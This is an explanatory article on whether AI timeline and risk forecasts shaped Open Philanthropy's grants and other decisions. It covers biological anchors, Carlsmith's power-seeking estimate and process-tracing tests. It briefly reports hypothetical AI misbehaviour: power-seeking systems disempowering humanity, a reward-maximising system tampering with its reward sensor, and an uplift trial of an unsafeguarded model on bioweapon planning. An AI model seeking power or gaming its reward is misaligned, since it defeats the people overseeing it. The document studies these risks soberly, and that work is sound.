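# Cases where AI risk models and forecasts changed funding, research or policy decisions

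## What counts as a forecast changing a decision?

Researchers have long tried to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach particular levels of ability and how much harm it could do. Since about 2015, charitable funders, AI companies and governments have cited such estimates to explain their spending, research priorities and rules. It is harder to establish whether the estimates changed those decisions, because officials can cite a report that didn't influence them or act on a forecast they never mention.

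### The kinds of work at issue

A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level. Forecasters often give only the median, the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. One common level is *transformative AI*, meaning AI that causes a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to a 2024 Open Philanthropy guide to its staff's writings, co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued in 2016 that transformative AI had a greater than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. That estimate gives one point on a timeline but not the median. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy used a method called *biological anchors*, which uses quantities found in biology to estimate the computation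 needed to train transformative AI, then estimates when someone could afford it.

Other work asks how likely a disaster is. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the question into six premises about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them (65%).
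2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would seek it but still look worth deploying (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically cuts what humanity's future could be worth (95%).

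Multiplying the premises' probabilities (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) gives about 5%. Carlsmith asked readers to treat the figure as tentative. His low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and by May 2022 he had raised his own estimate above 10%. He also warned that people may treat premises as more independent than they are, and that adding premises tends to lower the product. The first premise is a timeline forecast, so an error in it directly affects the risk estimate. Carlsmith set aside the question of which interventions would help, so a reader who accepted the 5% would still need another argument to set a budget.

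Compute-trend analysis is mostly record-keeping. A *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step, and a model's *training compute* is the total number of FLOP used to train it. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) compiled figures for 123 notable systems and used compute as a measurable proxy for progress. It found that training compute had doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and roughly every 6 months afterwards. An earlier analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, with only 15 systems, had found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018. Over five years, a 6-month doubling time multiplies compute about a thousandfold and a 3.4-month one about 200,000-fold, so a planner's choice of dataset can affect the projection more than everything else in it.

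A scenario is a story about the future with dates attached. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, drawing on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They gave it two endings and said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, not making recommendations. When they published it, 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their medians were somewhat later, so a policymaker who takes the title as the median has misread the forecast.

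The last kind of work is the uplift test. *Uplift* is how much more successful people are at a dangerous task with an AI system than with only other tools, such as web search. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises a trial run by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric, and the difference between the groups' scores is the uplift. The institute listed no such trial for the other six companies it covered, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

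### Forecasts and measurements

An uplift trial measures an existing system, while timelines, risk estimates and scenarios concern systems nobody has built yet. Compute trends can be either measurements or forecasts. The finding that training compute doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2022 is a measurement, and the claim that it will keep doubling at that rate until 2030 is a forecast. Another team can repeat a measurement within a month, but a foundation that acts on a forecast for 2040 will have spent its money long before anyone can check whether the forecast was right.

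Measurements need a risk model before they can inform a decision. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, questioned whether the laboratories' tests track the risk that amateurs will develop bioweapons. There are many steps between a written plan and a weapon, and a risk model has to account for them.

A forecast and a measurement can also both contribute to one decision. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing them while its newest model did not yet need them, because it forecast that models in the near future might. The measurement came from tests of Opus 4, which did better than earlier models had. Anthropic later explained that it could no longer confidently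 rule out uplift for people with basic scientific training.

### Five grades of evidence

Social scientists have studied for decades how officials use research. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) draws on a list by the sociologist Carol Weiss: officials may apply a finding directly to a problem, absorb it into how they think, use it to argue for a position, or use it because a mandate requires them to. Other scholars add ritual use, where an organisation collects information it does not intend to take seriously. The Council conceded that cases are hard to sort this way because the categories overlap and no one can observe what users are thinking.

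The grades below are therefore based on what documents can show. They were created to sort the cases in the following sections and are not established in the scholarly literature.

| Grade | Claim | Document that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Someone named the forecast in connection with the decision | A footnote in a strategy paper or an impact assessment |
| Read | The decision-maker took in the forecast before deciding | Minutes of a briefing, or testimony by someone present |
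| Stated basis | The decision-maker gave the forecast as a reason at the time of the decision | A grant write-up, or a recital (an opening paragraph of a law in which legislators give their reasons) |
| Built-in trigger | A written rule makes a measurement or estimate the condition for an action | The rule, plus the document with the value, such as a system card (a developer's published account of a model and its tests) |
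| Counterfactual influence | The decision would have differed without the forecast | Rarely one document; minutes and drafts from before and after the forecast arrived come closest |

A case can meet a higher grade without meeting a lower one. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) gives the example of a school district that adopts a curriculum without knowing that research supports it. If the research shaped the curriculum, it may have made a difference even though nobody in the district could have cited it.

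A citation does not prove that a forecast changed a decision, and modellers typically err by claiming too much influence. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt observed in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that many groups present themselves as the decisive force behind any new law, although no successful campaign is the work of one organisation. They compared two American campaigns with similar strategies and large resources. Health care reform became law in 2010, while the bill to cap carbon emissions never reached the Senate floor, and they thought the difference might be mostly luck. A modelling group that counts citations in its annual report is making the same kind of claim, often to donors who would like it to be true. Accurate prediction does not prove influence either. An *AI 2027* co-author foresaw sweeping controls on exports of AI chips in a scenario of August 2021, which speaks well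 of his judgement but does not show that anyone in government acted on it.

**Read.** The record's errors at this grade are mostly omissions, because private advice leaves no trace. Outsiders won't find a phone call or a staffer's one-page summary, though either can matter more than a published paper. Missing evidence is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. Contact is also easy to mistake for use. The volunteers behind the 2022 compute paper went on to found a research nonprofit, Epoch AI, whose *Making sense of AI* lists the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology among its partners. That establishes a channel into government, but not what officials did with anything that came through it.

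**Stated basis.** Officials cite reports to justify choices they have already made, so a stated reason does not prove that a forecast changed the decision. The National Research Council endorsed the political scientist William Gormley's judgement that when officials do use science, they more often use it to reinforce an opinion than to change one. A reason given with the decision is somewhat better evidence than one offered in an interview years later, but the official may still have found it after making up her mind. The Council also noted that opponents find evidence harder to ignore once an official has argued from it. A forecast cited only as justification may therefore influence the next decision.

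The Council's example of a **built-in trigger** is the census, whose results determine by formula how many seats each state gets in Congress. The Council considered such direct links uncommon. AI policy has two kinds. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a law or policy places duties on a model's developer. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance by a laboratory, at which stronger safeguards become due. Anthropic's safety policy requires the stronger safeguards if a model reaches the threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 lists the uplift trial among the tests made under that policy.

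People decide where a threshold lies and what to do with an unclear result, and the usual mistake is to attribute those choices to the number. Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards, and that its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure it needed. The policy shaped that decision but left the company room for judgement.

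**Counterfactual influence** is the difference between what someone decided and what they would have decided without the forecast. For example, a forecast can change the size, timing or purpose of a grant. The typical error in judging this influence is to overlook a common cause. A startling new AI system can lead forecasters to shorten their timelines and alarm legislators in the same month. The forecast and the law will then change together even if no legislator has read the forecast.

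Political scientists use process tracing to test causal claims within a single case. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts its tests by whether passing them is necessary or sufficient for accepting an explanation. Passing a *hoop test* is necessary but does little to confirm the claim. For example, the forecast must have reached the decision-maker before the decision. Passing a *smoking-gun test* is sufficient but not necessary. An example is minutes that record a board reversing itself and giving the forecast as its reason. A citation alone is a *straw in the wind*, which is only weak evidence. Passing a *doubly decisive* test is both necessary and sufficient, so it would confirm one explanation and eliminate the rest, but Collier cautioned that this is rare in social science. In a 2019 addendum, he also accepted Sherry Zaks's refinement that rival explanations do not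 always exclude one another, so a shock and a forecast can both contribute to a decision.

### An invented case

Suppose a foundation spends $20 million a year on AI safety and pays a research group for a report on timelines. The group delivers it in March, with a median date of 2041 for transformative AI, ten years earlier than the group's previous estimate. In June the foundation's board raises the budget to $40 million.

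The June board paper mentions the report in a footnote, so the forecast counts as *cited*. The research group tells donors that its work doubled the budget, but the footnote is not evidence of that. The board had paid for the report, and minutes from April record that the lead author presented the findings to it and took questions, so the forecast also counts as *read*.

A foundation may pay for a timelines report because it is already thinking of spending more, and it may choose an author whose views it knows. Real funders and modellers have been at least this close. Open Philanthropy funded the 2022 compute study's lead author, and Carlsmith wrote his risk estimate as one of its employees. He remarked that the people he talked to most about the subject were heavily selected for being worried about it. These ties don't make the findings wrong, but they mean that a report coming before the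 money is weak evidence that the report caused the funding.

The foundation says in its public write-up that it is spending more because timelines have shortened, which makes the report a *stated basis*. However much the write-up praises the report, it would be a *built-in trigger* only if the board had earlier adopted a rule, such as raising the budget to $40 million once the commissioned median falls below 2045. The median of 2041 would then trigger the increase, and one would want to know whether the board already expected a number below 2045 when it chose that threshold.

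Then someone finds a draft budget from February, a month before the report arrived, that proposes $35 million. Staff wrote it after an AI company released an unexpectedly capable model in January. The same release had led the forecasters to move their median earlier. If the board would otherwise have approved the draft, the report's *counterfactual influence* was $5 million a year, a quarter of the increase.

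Other documents in the same file would change the answer. If a February draft already proposed $40 million, the report had no effect on the size of the budget. Minutes showing that the board rejected any increase in February, then reversed itself in April and cited the new median as its reason, would be nearly conclusive evidence that the report caused the whole $20 million increase. If the board would have doubled the budget a year later anyway, the report brought the increase forward by a year, adding $20 million once rather than every year. These amounts don't depend on whether the median of 2041 turns out to be accurate.

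## Why did Open Philanthropy prioritise AI risk in 2016?

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, published two blog posts explaining why the organisation was making risks from advanced AI a major priority that year. One of his reasons was a forecast, and he also said what he would have done without it, which decision-makers seldom do. His answer can be partly checked against Open Philanthropy's earlier publications.

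### What the staff believed beforehand

Open Philanthropy began as a project of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded in 2007. Its first long treatment of AI risk was GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), which staff described as a shallow overview to help them decide what to study further. The overview's brief passage on timelines relied on recent surveys in which many AI researchers saw a substantial chance that, within 10 to 40 years, machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person.

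Open Philanthropy staff thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away. This counted against prioritising AI risk, because other people might do the most important work later, when the dangers were closer and easier to understand, and make early efforts redundant. But staff also thought that a mature research field could take years to build and that some risks might arrive sooner. The first question they listed for further work was whether they could get a better sense of how imminent advanced AI was.

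Luke Muehlhauser, a GiveWell research analyst, wrote a short study of that question and revised it three times between April and July 2016. He did no literature search, because he had followed the small field of AI forecasting since 2011 and thought he knew where the good work was. The survey he trusted most, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, had gone to the 100 most-cited living AI scientists. Their median answers gave a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs by 2024, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. The mean answers for the same three probabilities were later, at 2034, 2072 and 2168.

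Muehlhauser also considered projections of when a computer as powerful as the human brain would become affordable. He gave them very little weight, because estimates of how much computation the brain performs differed by many orders of magnitude and most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. The projections agreed fairly well with the survey, but the scientists surveyed may have had the best-known projections in mind when they answered.

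He summarised what anyone knew about timelines as "Very little." His own 70% confidence interval ran from about 10 to 120 years. He had also noticed that when he changed someone's mind about one part of their model, their overall estimate rarely moved. Their estimates may never have come from their models, and he acknowledged that the same could be true of his own forecasts.

### An estimate built on conversations

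In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10% "with moderate robustness" and at least 1% "with high robustness". He meant that he was fairly confident the most thorough investigation possible would arrive at 10% or more, and highly confident it would arrive at 1% or more.

He used the Müller and Bostrom survey but had major reservations about it. He thought the respondents had answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts. He also thought they might be unusually enthusiastic about AI, or might not have allowed for the money and people then pouring into the field.

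Karnofsky relied much more on discussions with three researchers who advised him: Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Over several months, they and three other early-career researchers listed "core open problems", the kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI systems could not. Karnofsky's reading was that the list was not clearly long. Further progress in deep learning, the technique of training many-layered networks on data behind most recent advances, might solve many of the problems, and one to three more breakthroughs as large as deep learning might be enough. The participants' personal estimates together implied a 10% or greater chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

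This forecast was a judgement, so an outsider can't rework it the way they can rework Carlsmith's six premises. Karnofsky conceded that undocumented conversations would not convince a stranger. The advisers were his close friends, and he did not consider them a representative sample of AI researchers.

Karnofsky said that a longer and more varied list of problems, or lower estimates from the advisers, could have brought his own figure well below 10%. For comparison, he gave meat grown from stem cells a 5% or lower chance of competing with ordinary meat within the same 20 years.

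Open Philanthropy staff had already cited the Müller and Bostrom survey in August 2015, when they expected the largest risks to be decades away. Most of the new evidence in May 2016 came from the advisers. Muehlhauser's study gave Karnofsky some reassurance that the published evidence didn't contradict the advisers, but its interval of 10 to 120 years could not have produced the 10% figure.

### How the number entered the argument

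Open Philanthropy chose its causes by importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (whether more effort would help). Karnofsky discussed each in turn in the second of the May posts, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

He assessed importance by expected value, multiplying the stakes by the chance that the work would matter. He judged the stakes to be so much higher than in any American policy issue the organisation had taken on that they more than made up for a 10% chance of the work being relevant within 20 years. He chose a 20-year window because philanthropy can take that long to build fields and institutions. He therefore considered a technology that might arrive within 20 years urgent for a funder.

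His argument that the risks were neglected relied little on the forecast. He saw a few small organisations working on them and knew of no other private funder as large as Elon Musk, who was by then focusing on OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company.

Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He used to think that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that technical work done now would almost certainly be irrelevant. He gave two reasons for having moved away from this view:

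- There was now, he believed, a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years. The objection is much weaker in that scenario, because the methods have less time to change.
- He had talked through specific technical problems with researchers and come to think that much of the work was worth doing however long transformative AI took. One such problem is that a system trained to maximise a reward signal might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward.

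Only the first reason depends on the forecast. The 10% estimate therefore supported the case twice, by raising the expected stakes and by weakening the objection to starting early. If the estimate was badly wrong, both arguments would lose force.

Karnofsky wrote in both posts that if he had thought the probability of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible, AI risk would still have been important enough to be a focus area, but Open Philanthropy would not have ranked it as highly that year. He didn't say what probability he would have called negligible, so it is unclear whether, say, 3% would have changed the plan.

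### Staff time first, then money

Open Philanthropy committed mostly staff time. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky wrote that Daniel Dewey would work on AI risk full-time, and that Karnofsky himself and his colleague Nick Beckstead would both give it significant time. Karnofsky and Beckstead were generalists, so the organisation would have less capacity for choosing other causes, which Karnofsky accepted for a year. He set goals of at least $10 million in grants each for biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, but none for AI. Promising AI grants were scarce, and he wanted to prepare for later giving.

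The main early grants in the record are these:

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 | Research on keeping AI robust and beneficial |
| March 2016 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | General support |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | $32,000 | General support |
| August 2016 | University of California, Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years | Launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI |
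| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 over three years | General support |
| 2018 | AI Impacts | $100,000 | General support |

The first award, to the Future of Life Institute, came nine months before the May 2016 posts. According to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*, it added money to a programme that Musk had paid for. (Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose wealth supports Open Philanthropy.) The institute's next grant, described in Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — General Support*, also came before the posts, but after Karnofsky had changed his mind about timelines. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists six grants to AI Impacts, the forecasting group whose work Muehlhauser had relied on, including two from these years.

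The first large grant after the posts went to the Berkeley centre led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a press article from that year, presented the grant as a result of AI's new place near the top of the priority list. The timing fits, and Karnofsky had named academic centres among the things he hoped to fund. But Open Philanthropy justified the grant as a way to establish AI safety as a research field and make it easier for researchers to enter. That reason would hold at least as well if transformative AI were 50 years away.

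The OpenAI grant has a clearer link to the forecast. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained the grant's size by arguing that AI risk would matter disproportionately if transformative AI came sooner than expected, "within 20 years, or perhaps even sooner", and that OpenAI would then probably be extraordinarily important. This argument requires only that short timelines be possible, not likely, and that the money do more good if they prove correct. Among other reasons, staff cited a general willingness to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect. They expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board.

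Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Amodei, one of the three advisers behind the 10% estimate, by then worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. These relationships could have influenced both the estimate and the grant. If they did, the estimate was a smaller part of the reason for the grant than the write-up implies.

### Would AI have become a priority anyway?

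Karnofsky had other reasons, and he said the biggest came earlier. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a personal document from 2016, he recalled that he had been sceptical since 2007 because few AI experts seemed worried about the value alignment problem, the difficulty of building AI systems whose objectives match human values. He took their silence to mean that they had strong counterarguments.

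In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that advanced AI could lead to human extinction. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, Russell agreed that the alignment problem was real, and the criticisms Karnofsky read did not persuade him. Reports from a Future of Life Institute conference in early 2015 convinced him that the counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. He also changed his mind about timelines during 2015, and listed this among several developments that "raised the appeal of the cause further". In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) called his overall shift from sceptic to advocate a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to take on AI risk.

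In a March 2015 update, Open Philanthropy staff already considered AI risk "highly important and worthy of investment", but ranked it behind biosecurity, in a second group with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. That ranking is close to where Karnofsky later said AI would have stayed without the estimate, and the update is the best check on his claim.

However, the staff had ranked AI second because they thought the field was thin and didn't know what would be left to fund after a $10 million gift from Musk, not because AI was far off. Both doubts had eased by 2016. The Future of Life Institute planned to award about $6 million in its first round and received more than 300 applications for nearly $100 million. Open Philanthropy had also paid Dewey to survey the field, then hired him. AI could have moved up the list for these reasons even if nobody had revised a timeline.

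Progress in AI is another possible common cause. Karnofsky's evidence for the 10% estimate included AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Separately, the excitement around deep learning had made him take the risks more seriously, because it suggested that people would build AI systems that act on their own and are hard to inspect.

In the second May post, Karnofsky acknowledged that his closest advisers and effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible, might form an "echo chamber". To test his views, he had asked 35 AI researchers outside his circle to talk, making a particular effort to find critics, and had held 25 conversations. He met fewer strong sceptics than he expected, but a few prominent researchers who he thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably understated disagreement with his views.

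The estimate was a *stated basis* for the 2016 priority and the size of the OpenAI grant. It also counts as *read*, but trivially, since the same man made the forecast and the decision. It was not a *built-in trigger*, because no rule tied the priority to a probability of 10% or any other figure.

The estimate probably had some *counterfactual influence*. It did not bring Open Philanthropy into AI risk, which was already on its priority list in March 2015, but it probably helped move AI from the second group to the top in 2016. Karnofsky said so twice when he announced the decision, and the earlier ranking is consistent with this. But doubts about crowding eased around the same time, and we can't separate the two effects from his testimony alone. A draft staffing plan from 2015, written after Dewey's survey but before Karnofsky revised his timeline, would come much closer to settling whether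 the estimate made a difference.

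## Did later reports steer Open Philanthropy's grants?

Outsiders could not check the conversations behind Karnofsky's 2016 estimate. Over the next seven years, Open Philanthropy staff published long reports on the same questions, with spreadsheets and numbered premises that anyone could dispute. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025) argued that two of them, Cotra's on timelines and Carlsmith's on power-seeking AI, typified badly mistaken views that had controlled the organisation's funding. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had sought some of that funding. Karnofsky and the AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris replied that Open Philanthropy had planned for shorter timelines or higher risk than the two reports suggested. If they are right, the reports influenced grants less than their fame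 suggests, and so did less damage than Yudkowsky believes.

### How biological anchors works

Cotra's 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines* compares the compute needed to train transformative AI with the compute somebody could afford. The amount needed falls as researchers find more efficient algorithms. The affordable amount rises as chips get cheaper and developers spend more, though the size of the world economy eventually limits their spending. In her model, transformative AI becomes possible when the affordable amount exceeds the amount needed.

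Nobody knows the requirement, so Cotra estimated it in six ways:

- The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a human brain performs while growing up.
- Three neural-network anchors assume a model that computes about as much per second as a brain and learns by current methods. They differ in the "horizon", which is how long the model must act before it finds out how well it did. A short horizon is seconds or minutes and a long one can be years, which makes every lesson more expensive.
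- The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the human genome has bytes, roughly 750 million.
- The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans.

The table gives Cotra's assumptions as a participant quoted them in the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. The last column comes from the simplified example below and is not Cotra's.

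| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Requirement halves every | Largest possible reduction | Year met in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 2030 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold | 2037 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 2043 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 2044 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 2053 |
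| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 2060 |

For illustration, suppose the largest affordable training run is 10²⁴ FLOP at the start of 2020 and grows by 0.3 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, doubling annually. The short-horizon requirement starts seven orders of magnitude higher and falls by about 0.1 orders a year. The gap therefore shrinks by 0.4 orders a year and closes after 17.5 years, in 2037.

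The long-horizon gap is 14 orders of magnitude. It closes faster at first, but in 2046 algorithmic improvement reaches its 10,000-fold limit, which leaves the requirement at 10³⁴. After that, only growth in affordable compute narrows the gap, which closes in 2053.

Cotra could draw on some measurements of halving times. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had found that the compute needed to match one well-known image classifier fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems had improved slightly faster over 21 years. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with halving times of 2 to 3.5 years. In the example, using the 16-month figure for the short-horizon anchor brings the date forward by only a year, to 2036, because the algorithms soon reach the 100-fold limit. Removing the limit as well brings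 the date forward to 2033.

The full model has a range of possible requirements around each median, so Cotra could calculate the chance that affordable compute was sufficient in any given year under each anchor. She then averaged those chances, weighting each anchor by how plausible she found it. A summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *Open Philanthropy Project*, gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. People usually quote her median as 2050.

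The weights are a matter of judgement, and they strongly affect the resulting date. If the six anchors in the example have equal weight, half the total weight is met by 2043. Putting more than half the weight on the long-horizon and evolution anchors moves that date to 2053 or later.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He had told Cotra that nobody knew the date, that her premises were clearly false and that, if she insisted on knowing the direction of the error, her timelines were too long. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called biological anchors a bad way to predict timelines, but better than all the others. He acknowledged a weak point in the assumption that human technology lags behind nature by a similar amount in different fields. The written support for this assumption was an eight-page document, and he wanted more examples and a test of whether the gap had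 held in 1950 or 2000.

### Carlsmith's low number and Davidson's shorter timeline

Yudkowsky called the six-step multiplication behind Carlsmith's original 5% estimate a "Multiple Stage Fallacy", in which an author makes almost any outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability. Six stages at 60% each give about 5%, while six at 90% give 53%, so a modest error repeated at every stage can change the answer about tenfold.

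Carlsmith had warned readers about this himself. The objection is arithmetically correct, but it does not show which of his premises is too low. Timelines are not the main reason for his low figure, since raising his first premise, that people can build the relevant systems by 2070, from 65% to certainty only increases the product to about 8%. Most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky is about what happens once such systems are possible.

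Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, published *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* in January 2023. He kept Cotra's comparison between required and affordable compute but also accounted for AI systems speeding up AI research before they are transformative, which Cotra had left out. If this help doubles the yearly progress of both hardware and algorithms from the start of 2032 in the example above, the short-horizon date moves from 2037 to 2034. The long-horizon date moves further, from 2053 to 2042, so the feedback matters most to people who expected a long wait.

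Shah recalled that Davidson's timelines were significantly shorter than Cotra's, while another Open Philanthropy report, on "semi-informative priors", had given significantly longer ones. Staff therefore had several estimates to choose from, and "Open Philanthropy's forecast" could refer to any of them.

Yudkowsky wanted evidence from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and opinion about AI began to shift. Davidson's report came out two months later, but someone who had worked on its engineering said that the basic model existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT. This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy did not produce a shorter timeline merely to follow the news, but it does not show that the spreadsheet affected a grant.

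### What Yudkowsky claimed

Yudkowsky described Open Philanthropy's position as a median of 30 years or more and a chance of "utter AI ruin" of 10% or less. He said its staff had told him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's views were representative, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to be based on roughly those premises.

He asked insiders to prove him wrong by showing that people with shorter timelines or higher risk estimates had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He would not count tolerance of internal dissent or public statements that AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared the author of such a statement to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance that it will go down within the week while others are trying to fill the lifeboats.

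Yudkowsky's own evidence is his recollection of undated conversations. If Open Philanthropy staff did tell MIRI this, the two reports come close to being a *stated basis* for decisions about MIRI. But staff may only have been advising an applicant on which assumptions to address, which would not show that those assumptions decided the outcome. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he was an outsider and might be missing information.

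A participant in the discussion explained Open Philanthropy's treatment of MIRI differently. This person recalled a grant write-up in which staff said they could have chosen any amount between $0.5 million and $1.5 million and had picked the lowest because of what a larger sum would signal. The participant had also heard that academics whom staff consulted dismissed MIRI as cranks. If so, a shorter timeline would not have helped MIRI much.

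### What the insiders replied

Shah accepted most of Yudkowsky's description of Open Philanthropy's beliefs. If he had to assign views to the organisation in about 2020, he would choose a median timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. He denied that these beliefs had made much difference to grants for technical research. He said grantmakers almost always want to plan for short timelines and high risk, because the future is easier to influence in those cases.

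Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, said that in November 2021, and broadly for several years before, he had put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. His median was ten years later than Cotra's, which supports Yudkowsky's memory that the leadership leaned towards longer timelines. By December 2025 Karnofsky thought such AI would more likely than not arrive by about 2031.

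He nevertheless said that a 10–50% chance by 2036 had seemed "plenty to motivate urgent action". While in charge, he had spent significant time on what the organisation should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He said that good predictions and good decisions take different skills, and he thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse choices, because many of them wanted less policy work or wanted to treat money spent as a measure of success.

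His view of the risk fits Yudkowsky's description less well. In August 2022, before ChatGPT, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone highly confident about whether AI would take over. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* quotes the later version, which specifies that he meant anyone who put the odds below 10% or above 90%. In 2025 he confirmed that this had been his view for most of the period. Karnofsky, who was in charge of the AI grants, was therefore unwilling to go as low as Carlsmith's 5%.

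Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding had targeted scenarios in which AI was less than 30 years away and the risk was above 10%. He said many staff held such views themselves, and most of those working on AI grants had thought a takeover more likely than Carlsmith did. He argued that the grants would have been very different if Open Philanthropy had done whatever was best assuming AI was more than 30 years away and the risk was below 10%.

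Shlegeris cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement that a 10% chance within 20 years was important to the priority he gave AI. The statement is evidence of what mattered in 2016, but it predates Cotra's report by four years, so it can't show how staff chose grants after reading the report. Shlegeris also acknowledged that he had offered evidence only about timelines, not risk.

With this comparison he answers Yudkowsky, but he doesn't measure how much Cotra's report influenced grants. That would require knowing what Open Philanthropy would have funded if her median had been 2035, or if she had never written the report. Nobody in the discussion produced a grant write-up or meeting minutes that gave her median, or Carlsmith's 5%, as the reason for the size of a grant.

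### When a median changes a grant

Invented numbers make Shah's argument easier to assess. Suppose a research grant does ten units of good if transformative AI arrives by 2036, because few other people will have had time to do the work, and one unit if it arrives later. A grant to train students does one unit of good in the early case and two in the late case. With a 15% chance of the early case, the research grant has an expected value of 2.35 units and the training grant 1.85.

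A new report then raises the chance of the early case to 35%, which makes the research grant worth 4.15 and the training grant 1.65. The funder would have chosen research either way, so the report does not change the choice, but it strongly supports a larger research budget.

The result depends on how much better the research grant does in the early case. If the training grant did four units of good in the late case, it would be the better choice at a 15% chance of the early case, with an expected 3.55 units, and the worse choice at 35%, with 2.95. Shah's claim is therefore most convincing for technical research that is urgent on short timelines and still useful on long ones. He said he did not know whether Open Philanthropy had been unwilling to fund campaigns to persuade the public that AI was close, and he recalled few such projects that were ready for funding in 2020.

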